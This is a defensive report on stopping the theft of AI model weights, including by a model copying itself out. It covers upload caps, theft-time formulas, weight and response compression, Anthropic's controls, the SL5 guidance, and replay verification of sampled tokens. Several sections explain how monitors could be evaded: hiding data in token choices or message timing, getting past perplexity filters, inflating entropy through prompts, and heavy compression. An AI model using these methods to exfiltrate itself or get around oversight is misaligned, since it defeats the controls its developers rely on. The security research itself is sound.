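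Alageel and Maffeis had better results with EarlyCrow, which builds a history for each pair of machine and destination. They tested it on 14 families of malware that were not in its training data. Without decrypting the traffic, it caught at least one command server for 13 of the families and every server for nine, and wrongly flagged 0.74% of harmless traffic. At that rate, a company with 100,000 pairs a day would get 740 false alarms. Some of the servers it missed were backup channels that carried very little data, and a careful thief would also send very little. The researchers recorded each connection for only 15 minutes, so the experiment didn't test thefts that last for weeks.

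The malware in that test was new to the detector, but the harmless traffic came from the same sources as before. When a company installs a detector, the company's ordinary traffic is also new to it. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) measured how well a detector of botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices, handles unfamiliar traffic. Its F1 score was 0.83 when its training data included all five of the study's datasets, but averaged 0.56 when the researchers tested it on a dataset they had left out of training.

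A buyer should therefore ask for a detector's results on networks it wasn't trained on, and run it on the company's own traffic for a few months before relying on its alarms. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues recommend using detectors like theirs to choose which traffic an analyst should look at, not to block connections automatically.

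## Setting an upload limit

All the detectors described so far can miss a theft, and a busy analyst can dismiss a true alarm. An upload limit works even when nobody notices the thief. A device at the edge of the network zone where the weights are stored lets out only a set amount of data per day and delays or drops the rest, whatever it contains. An intruder who controls every server inside the zone still can't send out more than the limit allows.

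In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping uploads from inference servers. He reasoned that model weights are so large that a cap the company can tolerate might stretch their theft over weeks or months. Counting bytes is also much simpler than judging what they mean, so an attacker has fewer ways to fool the device that enforces the cap. The cap applies equally to a human thief and to a model that tries to copy itself out.

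### Greenblatt's reasons and his odds

A cap is only practical if customers can still get their responses under it. Greenblatt expected this partly because of how developers spend money. By a common rule, training is most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per weight. A company that expects its best model to write far more than that would usually do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore guessed that a top model would generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it saw in training, and possibly only about one token per weight.

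Much of the text a model handles also never has to leave the building. Prompts are incoming traffic. If the model drafts ten answers and picks one, only that one is sent out, and its intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on servers in the same building. The text that does leave compresses well. A thief can't use the whole connection to send out weights, because customers waiting for answers would notice the delay.

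Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that an upload cap could cheaply ensure that nobody gets the weights without defeating the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing responses and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence even without that guarantee. These odds are informed guesses, as he wrote that he was not a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the subject.

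To illustrate the scale, he imagined a future 100-terabyte model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would fill 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. Both the model size and the compression rate now look optimistic. Large models still take up only one to several terabytes. In a small experiment that Fabien Roger ran for the essay, compression got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would fill 100 terabytes, 50 times the size of a two-terabyte model.

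### Whether daily output is now as large as the weights

Greenblatt called the ratio of a model's output to the size of its weights the main uncertainty in his proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, and Greenblatt guessed that a tenth came from GPT-4. At four bytes per token, GPT-4's share is about 44 gigabytes a day. He put GPT-4's compressed weights at about 1 terabyte, so a thief who used every outgoing byte would have needed 23 days.

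Usage has since grown much faster than model size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 3 terabytes a day in total. The model in its example takes up 3.6 terabytes. OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of those were in responses, the responses came to about 3.5 terabytes a day. If an upload limit allowed that much traffic, a thief who could use all of it would have the example model's weights in about a day.

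Each cap can be lower than these totals suggest, because it applies to one site and one model. If ten data centres share 3.5 terabytes equally, each needs only 350 gigabytes, although a thief who controls several of them can take a different part of the weights from each. Newer models may also send out less text per unit of computation. A later comment on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's essay argues that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 probably used more computation per token shown to the customer than the original GPT-4, since most of their reasoning stayed hidden.

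A cap is easiest to set for a model that has no customers, because it needs to send out only what the company's own staff use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping a model in-house that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best at the time. The hardest case is a small, cheap model that writes an enormous amount of text, and Greenblatt acknowledged that his scheme would protect such models less well.

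For a popular model that sends out uncompressed text, an upload limit no longer seems able to provide a strong guarantee against theft at low cost. It could still realistically be a useful layer of defense if the company can shrink its own traffic or limit how much of that traffic a thief can use.

### How long a theft takes

A defender can estimate the time with a short formula:

T = M × k ÷ (B × s)

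T is the number of days the theft takes and M is the size of the model. k is the fraction of that size that remains after the thief compresses the weights. B is the amount of data that leaves each day, which the cap limits, and s is the share of it that the thief can use. Brown and colleagues use the same formula but split B into the number of accounts the thief controls and the amount of data each one receives.

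If the company has a chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing a T-day theft undetected is (1 − p)^T. The table applies both formulas to a 1-terabyte model with p at 5%. Each row changes one thing and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Situation | Time to steal the model | Chance of finishing unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB leaves each day and the thief can use all of it | 1 day | 95% |
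| A cap of 0.1 TB a day | 10 days | 60% |
| The thief shrinks the weights 16-fold | 15 hours | 97% |
| The thief can use only 1% of the traffic | 62.5 days | 4% |

Compression by the thief more than cancels the tenfold reduction from the cap. The share of traffic that the thief can use has the largest effect in the table and is also the hardest number to know. A thief who controls the servers but has to hide the data inside normal responses can use only a small part of each response, and must also be able to collect those responses. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could run at most 0.2% of a service's accounts without raising suspicion, and could use at most a tenth of the data each account received. Together, these limits leave the thief 0.02% of the traffic.

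The formula also shows how much a cap depends on detection. Brown and colleagues set the daily chance of detection at 0.1%, assuming that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. At that rate, the thief in the last row has a 94% chance of finishing. They acknowledge a limitation, which is that their calculation uses the same daily chance of detection however fast the thief works. In practice, a thief who takes more each day is easier to notice.

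To choose a cap, the defender can rearrange the formula as B = M × k ÷ (T × s). To keep the thief's chance of success to 1% when p is 5%, the theft has to take at least 90 days. If the thief can shrink the weights 16-fold and use 1% of the traffic, the cap should be about 70 gigabytes a day. If the thief can use 10% of the traffic, the cap should be about 7 gigabytes a day. A cautious company would calculate the cap for both cases.

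The kind of output matters too, because pictures and sound need far more data than text. The next table uses the upper end of Brown and colleagues' estimates for their 3.6-terabyte model and a thief who controls 200,000 accounts. The last column assumes the thief has shrunk the weights 32-fold, a level of compression that Brown and colleagues describe as extreme.

| What each user receives a day | Data a thief could use a day | Time for full weights | Time for shrunken weights |
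|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A single image a day makes the theft about fifty times faster. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the point where finished images, speech and video go out to users. The language model then sends only text across its own boundary, so the upload limit there can stay low.

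### Allowing for compressed weights

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they rarely shrink them below a quarter of their original size because the compressed model must stay fast and accurate. Thieves can compress the weights much further if they accept a file that takes a lot of computing to restore. Brown and colleagues report that thieves could therefore shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality.

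Their evidence is much stronger for the low end of that range. The 16-fold figure comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a model with only 1.5 billion weights. Compression reduced it from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, lost more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at about 7-fold compression and to 48.5% at about 11-fold, but the researchers used only a twentieth as much text to restore it.

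The upper end is an extrapolation from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. After a 160-fold reduction in size, the restored weights stayed very close to the originals by a mathematical measure of error. The researchers lacked the computing power to run full evaluations on this model, so they don't know how well the restored version would answer questions. They also found signs that larger models compress better, which is worrying because the models most worth stealing are much larger than any they tested.

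A company should still set its cap by the size of the compressed weights, because compression methods improve and nobody can recall a stolen file. Compressing a 1-terabyte model 100-fold reduces it to 10 gigabytes. Under a cap of 0.1 terabytes a day, a thief who can use all of the allowed traffic needs 2.4 hours to send the compressed file, and one who can use 1% needs ten days.

It is safer for the company to multiply the number of weights by the bits per weight that a thief might need than to start from the size of the file on disk. Brown and colleagues measured their reductions from two bytes per weight, so a model stored at one byte per weight would shrink by a smaller factor. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, and at 1.15 bits each they would take up 144 gigabytes, a 7-fold reduction. The 62.5 gigabytes in the worked example is therefore based on more compression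 than their best-tested result supports.

Attempts to make the weights themselves harder to steal have been less successful. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but its compressed file was only 3% to 10% larger as a result. Following an idea Greenblatt mentioned, they also tested regularly rearranging the weights, without affecting the model's responses, so that pieces taken on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model at once proved much harder. They had better results with forensic watermarks, which help an owner identify stolen weights afterwards.

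### Compressing the responses

A company can also lower its cap by shrinking its legitimate traffic. In Greenblatt's design, the protected model runs in an inner zone, and a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate runs both inside and outside that zone. As the protected model writes a response, both copies of the weaker model predict each token, and the inner zone sends only enough information to correct the prediction. A token to which the weaker model assigned a 50% probability takes 1 bit to send. At 99%, it takes about 0.0145 bits, so predictable phrases add almost nothing to the traffic.

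*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* measured the limits of this and related methods. The first three rows of the table come from real conversations with chatbots, the fourth from competition mathematics, and the last from benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 0.77 | The exact response |
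| Prediction by a general language model | 0.18 | The exact response |
| Prediction with an adapter trained on the topic | 0.09 | The exact response |
| A short rewrite, then prediction | 0.034 to 0.039 | A shorter version |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | A weaker model's revised answer |

With the right adapter, a company that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day could compress it to about 90 gigabytes, just under the cap in the worked example. Choosing the adapter automatically from the customer's prompt was almost as good, with a compression ratio of 0.10. Compression could be about twice as strong when measured against plain text, because the paper measures the original text as token numbers, which take up about half as much space.

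The short rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals. Choosing the most compressible answer made little difference to test accuracy, but the researchers didn't check whether the answers were still clear or useful for learning. A student who asks for an explanation may want the steps that the rewrite removes.

The last method works like the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small Claude model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus, a much stronger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The inner zone can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the questions, so only the ten answers have to leave the zone, at one bit each. With this method, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone couldn't on the easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

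Those results leave most of the harder problems unsolved, and they probably overstate how well the method works, because Opus could see the correct solution when it answered the questions, which it couldn't for a real customer. On the easier benchmarks, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the benefit came from Haiku checking its own work. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Haiku did better alone, recovering 10.8% of the problems, compared with 6.9% when Opus helped. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped only slightly and inconsistently.

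The transcripts show two common failures. Sometimes Haiku checked every step of a solution that started from the wrong set-up, and Opus confirmed each step. On programming problems, Haiku often asked about side issues, such as whether to label the types of its variables, and never asked about the actual bug. A small model that lacks a necessary fact may also be unable to come up with a question that would reveal it. The researchers haven't tested the method on advice or creative writing, where there may be no correct answer to ask about.

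For now, exact compression is the practical choice, with rewriting for customers who want short answers. Exact compression is fragile, though, because the two copies of the weaker model must calculate identical probabilities. Small differences between chips or in how a server groups requests can make the rest of a response unreadable. The company then has to send that response again in full, so the upload limit must leave room for these repeats.

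### Where to enforce the cap

The thief may control the inference servers, so the cap has to be on equipment that those servers can't change. Greenblatt suggests a data centre where every cable passes through a single entrance. Optical splitters there would copy the signal to several independent meters, preferably from different manufacturers. A meter can be simple, with no network connection and a display that staff read in person.

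A slow outgoing cable can also limit uploads. A line that carries 10 megabits per second can move at most 108 gigabytes a day, even if an intruder disables every meter, compared with 10.8 terabytes for an ordinary gigabit line. Prompts and software can come in over separate, faster cables, ideally ones that can physically carry data only inward.

The meters have to count everything that crosses the boundary, including remote logins, name lookups and the addressing information on each packet. A thief could also send data through the timing of messages, although Greenblatt expected that defenders could keep such leaks very small.

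Every site that holds the weights needs its own cap, including sites that belong to partners. A thief who controls ten sites, each capped at 0.1 terabytes a day, can take a terabyte a day. Anthropic also sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the list of controls it required partners to match in 2025 doesn't include bandwidth limits.

Customer traffic varies over the day. A service that averages 70 gigabytes a day might send three times its average rate in the busiest hour, which takes nearly 20 megabits per second. A limit of 20 megabits per second would allow more than 210 gigabytes a day, so a thief could use the spare capacity at night. The company can avoid this by combining two limits, such as 20 megabits per second at any moment and 100 gigabytes in any 24 hours.

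An organization that sets a daily upload limit also has to decide in advance what happens when the limit is reached. Raising it automatically would defeat its purpose, and cutting off every customer would put staff under great pressure to raise it manually. A better plan is to postpone work that isn't urgent and then switch some customers to a weaker model outside the zone. The security team should treat reaching the limit as a possible theft until someone finds another explanation.

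Any allowance that normal traffic doesn't use is also a risk. If normal traffic is 70 gigabytes a day and the cap is 100, a thief could take 30 gigabytes a day without delaying any responses, and would have the 62.5 gigabytes of compressed weights in about two days. If the customer gateway checks outgoing bytes against token counts, the thief has to hide the data inside responses, where much less fits.

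Some legitimate transfers, such as copying a new version to another data centre, are as large as the model itself. If the company exempts a 10-gigabit line from the upload limit for this purpose, a thief who discovers the line can take 1 terabyte in about 13 minutes, regardless of the cap on the main line. Crash reports can be a less obvious exception, because they may contain a copy of the server's memory, including the model's weights.

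For large transfers, it is better for staff to carry encrypted drives between sites under guard. Greenblatt suggests this for moving a finished model from the data centre where the company trained it to the one that serves customers. Carrying drives is slower and creates another copy to track, but it avoids a permanent fast route out of the zone.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's use of bandwidth limits to protect model weights is the best documented of any developer's. In May 2025, the company announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is stealing a model. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. The accompanying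 report called the controls experimental and described them as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

The limits were still in use the following year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists them first among ten notable controls and explains that they slow the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" and make it easier to detect. This wording is more modest than the 2025 goal. As in 2025, the company didn't claim that its controls would stop nation-states or well-placed insiders.

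An April update on Claude Mythos Preview repeated the list and added the concern that Anthropic sometimes gave the model itself relatively sensitive access inside the company, which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. An upload limit still applies to a model with such access if the model can't change the limit.

The second risk report came out in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them and didn't identify which six. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that neither it nor any other leading developer could reliably stop a nation-state from stealing weights. It expected prevention to get harder as companies add computing sites with uneven security and as restrictions on other ways of copying a model make theft more attractive.

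None of this shows how well the limits work. Neither the 2025 report nor the February one gives their size, so an outsider can't calculate T. Keeping the size secret is reasonable, since a thief could use it to plan a theft, but an independent auditor could check it under a confidentiality agreement.

### The SL5 guidance

The most demanding public guidance comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a standard of protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft adapts the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, in which SC-7(10) is the control for preventing exfiltration.

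The draft calls for hardware that physically limits how much data can leave a "Weight Enclave", an isolated zone within one building that holds the weights and the systems that need them. The limit should hold even if every detector fails. Thiergart and colleagues state that the main assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If it isn't, the company needs other controls.

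They also suggest ways to save bandwidth. Systems that need large amounts of data from the model can move inside the enclave. The company can remove the model's reasoning before sending a response, or combine many results into a summary. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out.

Data too large for the upload limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. That could make it very hard to train one model across several data centres, which normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. One speculative possibility in the draft is for sites to exchange drives once a day, but the draft lists the problem as an open question.

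The draft is less useful to a company with millions of customers, because its enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connections and its main use case is a developer whose models do AI research internally. It also leaves the bandwidth thresholds, the numbers a company needs most, as an open question. Until the task force sets them, a developer can calculate its own cap from the formula for T.

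### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A fast theft finishes before the company can respond, even if an alarm sounds immediately. Without a cap, the 62.5 gigabytes in the worked example could leave over a 10-gigabit line in 50 seconds. The main purpose of a cap is to prevent such thefts, which it can do even if nobody has identified the thief.

An intermediate theft takes days or weeks and uses enough of the traffic for someone to notice, so the result depends on how quickly staff respond. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so a company that stops a theft when it is 80% complete has prevented most of the harm.

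A cap of 0.1 terabytes a day barely gives staff enough time to catch a theft. A thief who can use the whole cap would finish in 15 hours, and could do it between Friday evening and Saturday morning, when few staff are at work. To make the same theft outlast a three-day weekend, the cap would have to be about 21 gigabytes a day.

A slow theft is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic. The cumulative-sum test takes most of a year to detect an extra 20 megabytes a day. At that rate, though, stealing the compressed weights would take more than eight years, and the model would be long out of date by then. A thief who hides the weights inside normal responses could go faster, because the total number of bytes wouldn't change. At 1% of the traffic allowed under the 0.1-terabyte cap, the theft would take about two months. If replay verification, which recomputes a sample of responses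 to look for tampering, could reduce the usable share to 0.1%, the theft would take 20 months, and the company might well have replaced the model by then.

An upload cap therefore rules out fast theft, and good monitoring forces a thief to work slowly. A patient thief still has plenty of time to steal the weights if a company has only the cap, and a company with only monitoring may notice the theft but fail to stop it in time.

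### Why caps do little for small files

The table shows how long several thefts would take under a cap of 0.1 terabytes a day.

| What leaves | Size | Using all of the traffic | Using 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion-weight model, compressed | 62.5 GB | 15 hours | 62.5 days |
| A 70-billion-weight model, compressed | 8.75 GB | 2.1 hours | 8.75 days |
| The larger CyberGym file taken from Hugging Face | 731 MB | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
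| An adapter | 200 MB | 3 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Less than a second | Less than a second |

To make the adapter take ten days to upload at full use of the cap, the company would have to lower the cap to 20 megabytes a day. That is about 5 million tokens, or 50 short books, which might be enough for a small research team but not for a public service.

A cap can protect a training set of many terabytes, just as it protects weights, but not a few megabytes of expert answers. Thieves can also compress text well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns that someone with access to a model could use the paper's methods to extract more proprietary information per bit.

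Greenblatt points out that an intruder could run the model on the hacked servers without any monitoring, instead of stealing the weights. An upload limit caps how much text the intruder gets this way, but a few pages could be enough to do harm.

No practical upload limit is low enough to prevent the theft of keys. The SL5 draft therefore requires AI chips to keep their keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read, so that an intruder who controls the server has no key to send.

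## Checking model responses for hidden data

A company can't block its inference server's responses to customers without shutting down the service. An intruder who controls the server could hide stolen data in the wording of ordinary answers. These answers would leave through the approved gateway, match no stored fingerprint and add nothing to the day's byte count. *Replay verification* can detect this. The company recomputes a sample of its responses on a trusted machine and checks whether the model would have produced those words.

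### How a model chooses its words

Language models write one token at a time. For each one, the model scores every token in its vocabulary (often 150,000 or more) on how well it would continue the text, and the server turns the scores into probabilities. After "The soup was", a model might give "hot" 40%, "good" 30% and "cold" 10%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The server then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Because sampling makes answers vary, an intruder can hide data in the choice of tokens, and a customer who reads "good" can't tell whether it was picked at random or by an intruder.

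A computer calculates its random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*. The same seed always produces the same series, so anyone who has the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can work out which token the server should have picked. Most current software samples with the Gumbel-max trick, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking model outputs. The server uses the seed to calculate a random number g for each token, then picks the token with the highest total of

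score ÷ T + g

where T, the temperature, controls how much chance affects the choice.

### Looking for odd text

Adam Karvonen had proposed a simpler check in July 2024. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, he suggested running all outgoing data through a small language model and blocking or flagging anything that didn't look like natural language. The filter measures perplexity, which is how surprising the small model finds a text on average:

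perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Here p₁ is the probability that the small model gave to the first token, and so on for all N tokens. If it gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Weights sent as if they were text would be gibberish, with a perplexity in the hundreds of thousands.

The filter takes little compute, and it can check responses after they are sent, so customers don't have to wait for it. It can also produce many false alarms and still be useful. Karvonen calculated that even if 100 megabytes of odd-looking text went out every day, a thief would need 20,000 days to send 2 terabytes that way. He expected images and audio to be harder to filter.

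But a perplexity filter stops only a careless thief. It measures how natural a text is, and most questions have many natural answers, so a thief can hide data in the choice among them. Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn showed in 2002 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide data so well that no practical test of the text alone will find it.

Karvonen and colleagues later demonstrated a related weakness in detectors that use only the probability of a response. They replaced the model Llama 3.1 8B with a compressed version and adjusted one setting until its responses were, on average, as probable as the original's. A probability-only detector then did little better than chance, while one that also used the seed still worked.

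### Replaying a response

Replay verification starts at the customer gateway, which records each response along with its prompt, its seed, and the versions of the model and software that produced it. The inference server can't be trusted to keep this record, because an intruder who controlled it could record one response and send another.

The company then picks some of the records at random and keeps its choice secret from the inference server. A trusted machine with its own copy of the model recomputes the responses in those records.

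The trusted machine reads the prompt and the original response together, in one pass, and calculates the scores at every position given the text that the customer received. If it wrote the answer again from scratch, one harmless difference early on would change everything after it, because the model bases each token on the ones before. An answer that began "The soup was good" would soon have little in common with one that began "The soup was hot". Reading the response in one pass is also faster, because the machine can process many positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

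Finally, the machine uses the seed to work out which token the server should have picked at each position, and compares it with the token the server sent. In a response with no hidden data, nearly all the tokens match. Hidden data causes more mismatches, because the intruder has to change some of the tokens to encode it.

Replay takes computing power and also gives the company more to protect. The trusted machine holds another copy of the weights, and the records contain a large number of customers' conversations. The company's inventory should include both.

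Checking responses can also reveal ordinary faults, which may be a more persuasive reason to pay for it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the server from picking the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

### Allowing for rounding

Some mismatches are harmless. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling.

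These differences affect the response only when two tokens are almost tied. The table shows how a mismatch might arise.

| Token | Total on the server | Total on the trusted machine |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 7.312 | 7.309 |
| good | 7.310 | 7.311 |
| cold | 4.950 | 4.951 |

The server sent "hot" and the trusted machine computed "good", but their scores were only 0.002 apart, so rounding is a reasonable explanation. Rounding would not explain the server sending "cold", which scored more than 2 lower.

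In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The tests covered three models, with about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups had deliberate faults, such as compressed weights or the wrong seed, and the others had none.

The trusted machine should use the same chips and software as the server. With matching equipment, the seed-based check reliably found all the faults in all three models, given a few thousand tokens. When the researchers allowed for variation between different chips, the check's standard score could no longer distinguish the two smallest faults from harmless variation in one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft tokens for it to accept or reject. A company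 that uses speculative decoding would need to adapt the check and might have to keep more detailed records.

### What the company has to trust

In 2025, Roy Rinberg and colleagues worked out how to use replay against weight theft and set out the conditions the method depends on. An intruder who can break any of these conditions can get around the check.

| Condition | What an intruder could do otherwise | What helps |
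|---|---|---|
| Data leaves only in the words of responses | Signal through the timing or length of messages | Send responses at a steady pace and pad them to standard lengths |
| The trusted machine runs the right code | Make it approve everything | Have a separate team run it, and let it send out only its verdicts |
| The records are complete and unaltered | Replace a record with a harmless one | Record at the gateway and store hashes where the server can't reach them |
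| Nobody can predict which records the company will check | Tamper only with the others | Choose at random, after the response has gone |
| A trusted system supplies the seeds | Choose seeds that make tampering easier to hide | Generate them outside the server and don't let customers set them |

The trusted machine is probably the hardest to guarantee, because an intruder who broke into the inference servers may be able to break into it the same way. But it needn't be fast or always connected, so the company can run it on simpler software and keep it offline most of the time.

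*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would help with both timing signals and altered records. It would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world, rewrite the parts of each packet's addressing information that could carry hidden data, change the packets' timing and store a hash of their contents. An inspector could later ask for the original data and check it against the hash. The device is only a design so far, intended for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. The researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

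### How many responses to check

The number of checks depends on the fraction of responses that are bad, and hardly at all on how many responses the service sends. If that fraction is p, the chance that k random checks include at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of records are bad, and a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For a service that sends ten million responses a day, that means checking about one response in 3,000.

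One bad response rarely proves anything, because honest responses contain mismatches too. Rinberg's team calculated that if 1% of responses are bad, 460 checks have a 99% chance of including a bad one, but it takes 12,460 checks to have the same chance of including 100.

### A ceiling on what can leak

Rinberg's team calculated the most hidden data that any attack could send without failing the check, rather than testing specific attacks. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and generated responses of up to 500 tokens with four Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 3 billion to 30 billion weights. At each position, they counted the tokens that the check would accept. A position with only one acceptable token can't carry any hidden data, and a position with two can carry at most one bit.

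For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the ceiling on hidden data was less than 0.5% of what the same tokens could carry without a check. A theft that would have taken two days would therefore take more than 200 times as long, or over a year.

The great strength of this approach is that the ceiling applies even to undiscovered methods of hiding data. But the ceiling was measured on ordinary conversations. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker also controlled the prompts. That is a realistic threat for a public service, because an intruder's accomplice can sign up as a customer.

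Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token, which still comes to tens of megabits per second for a large cluster at full capacity. At 20 megabits per second, a terabyte would leave in less than five days, so replay needs to be combined with an upload limit. Under a cap of 0.1 terabytes a day, about 25 billion tokens can leave daily, and at 0.1 bits each they could carry roughly 310 megabytes. Stealing a trillion-weight model compressed to 62.5 gigabytes would then take about 200 days, or roughly 60 to 118 days at the smaller slowdowns that Kezins found.

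The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the paper by Rinberg's team gives different figures in different places. Its abstract gives a rate below 0.01% of harmless tokens. Even at 0.01%, a 500-token response would have about a 5% chance of containing a wrongly flagged token, so a company that checked 3,200 such responses a day would have more than 150 flagged responses to investigate.

### Turning mismatches into an alarm

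The check by Rinberg's team sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if the server could plausibly have picked it with that seed. Otherwise, it is "suspicious" if it is among the model's highest-scoring tokens and "dangerous" if it isn't. The team deliberately let each company decide how many such tokens should raise an alarm, and over what period.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. They generated responses with and without hidden data from four models. For each test, they then built 1,000 streams of 250 responses by drawing repeatedly from 250 recorded responses. The rule flagged every harmless stream and none of the streams from the simpler of their two attacks, in which the intruder doesn't know the seed.

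The check missed the attack because the tampered tokens were always among the model's highest-scoring ones, so they counted as suspicious but never as dangerous. In harmless responses, sampling sometimes legitimately picks a low-scoring token, and a rounding difference at that point looks dangerous. The harmless streams were also long, at roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, each would contain an average of 5 to 11 wrongly flagged tokens, so it would almost certainly raise an alarm.

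These results are a fair criticism of the one-token alarm, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose. The results don't contradict the ceiling on how much a thief can send, because that ceiling doesn't depend on when the alarm goes off.

The paper's own test adds up evidence over many responses. It caught every stream from the simpler attack on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms.

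### The sequential test

The test uses the margin between the expected token and the runner-up, because rounding rarely reverses a wide margin. For each response, the defender sets A to 1 if there was any mismatch at a position where the margin was at least a given threshold, and to 0 otherwise. The defender repeats this for seven thresholds, from zero up to a margin of more than 2.

For each threshold, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often harmless responses give A = 1. The evidence starts at 1, and after every response the defender multiplies it by

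1 + λ(A − q)

where λ controls how much each response counts. The defender averages the evidence for the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

Suppose q is 0.02 and λ is 25 for one of the thresholds. A response with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1 + 25 × 0.98 = 25.5, and one without multiplies it by 1 − 25 × 0.02 = 0.5. Three events in six responses might go like this:

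| Response | A | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 25.5 | 325 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 163 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 81 |
| 6 | 1 | 25.5 | 2,073 |

Even if the evidence for the other six thresholds were zero, the average would be 2,073 ÷ 7 = 296, which is enough to raise an alarm. If harmless responses gave A = 1 exactly 2% of the time, three or more of six responses would have A = 1 only about once in 6,500 tries.

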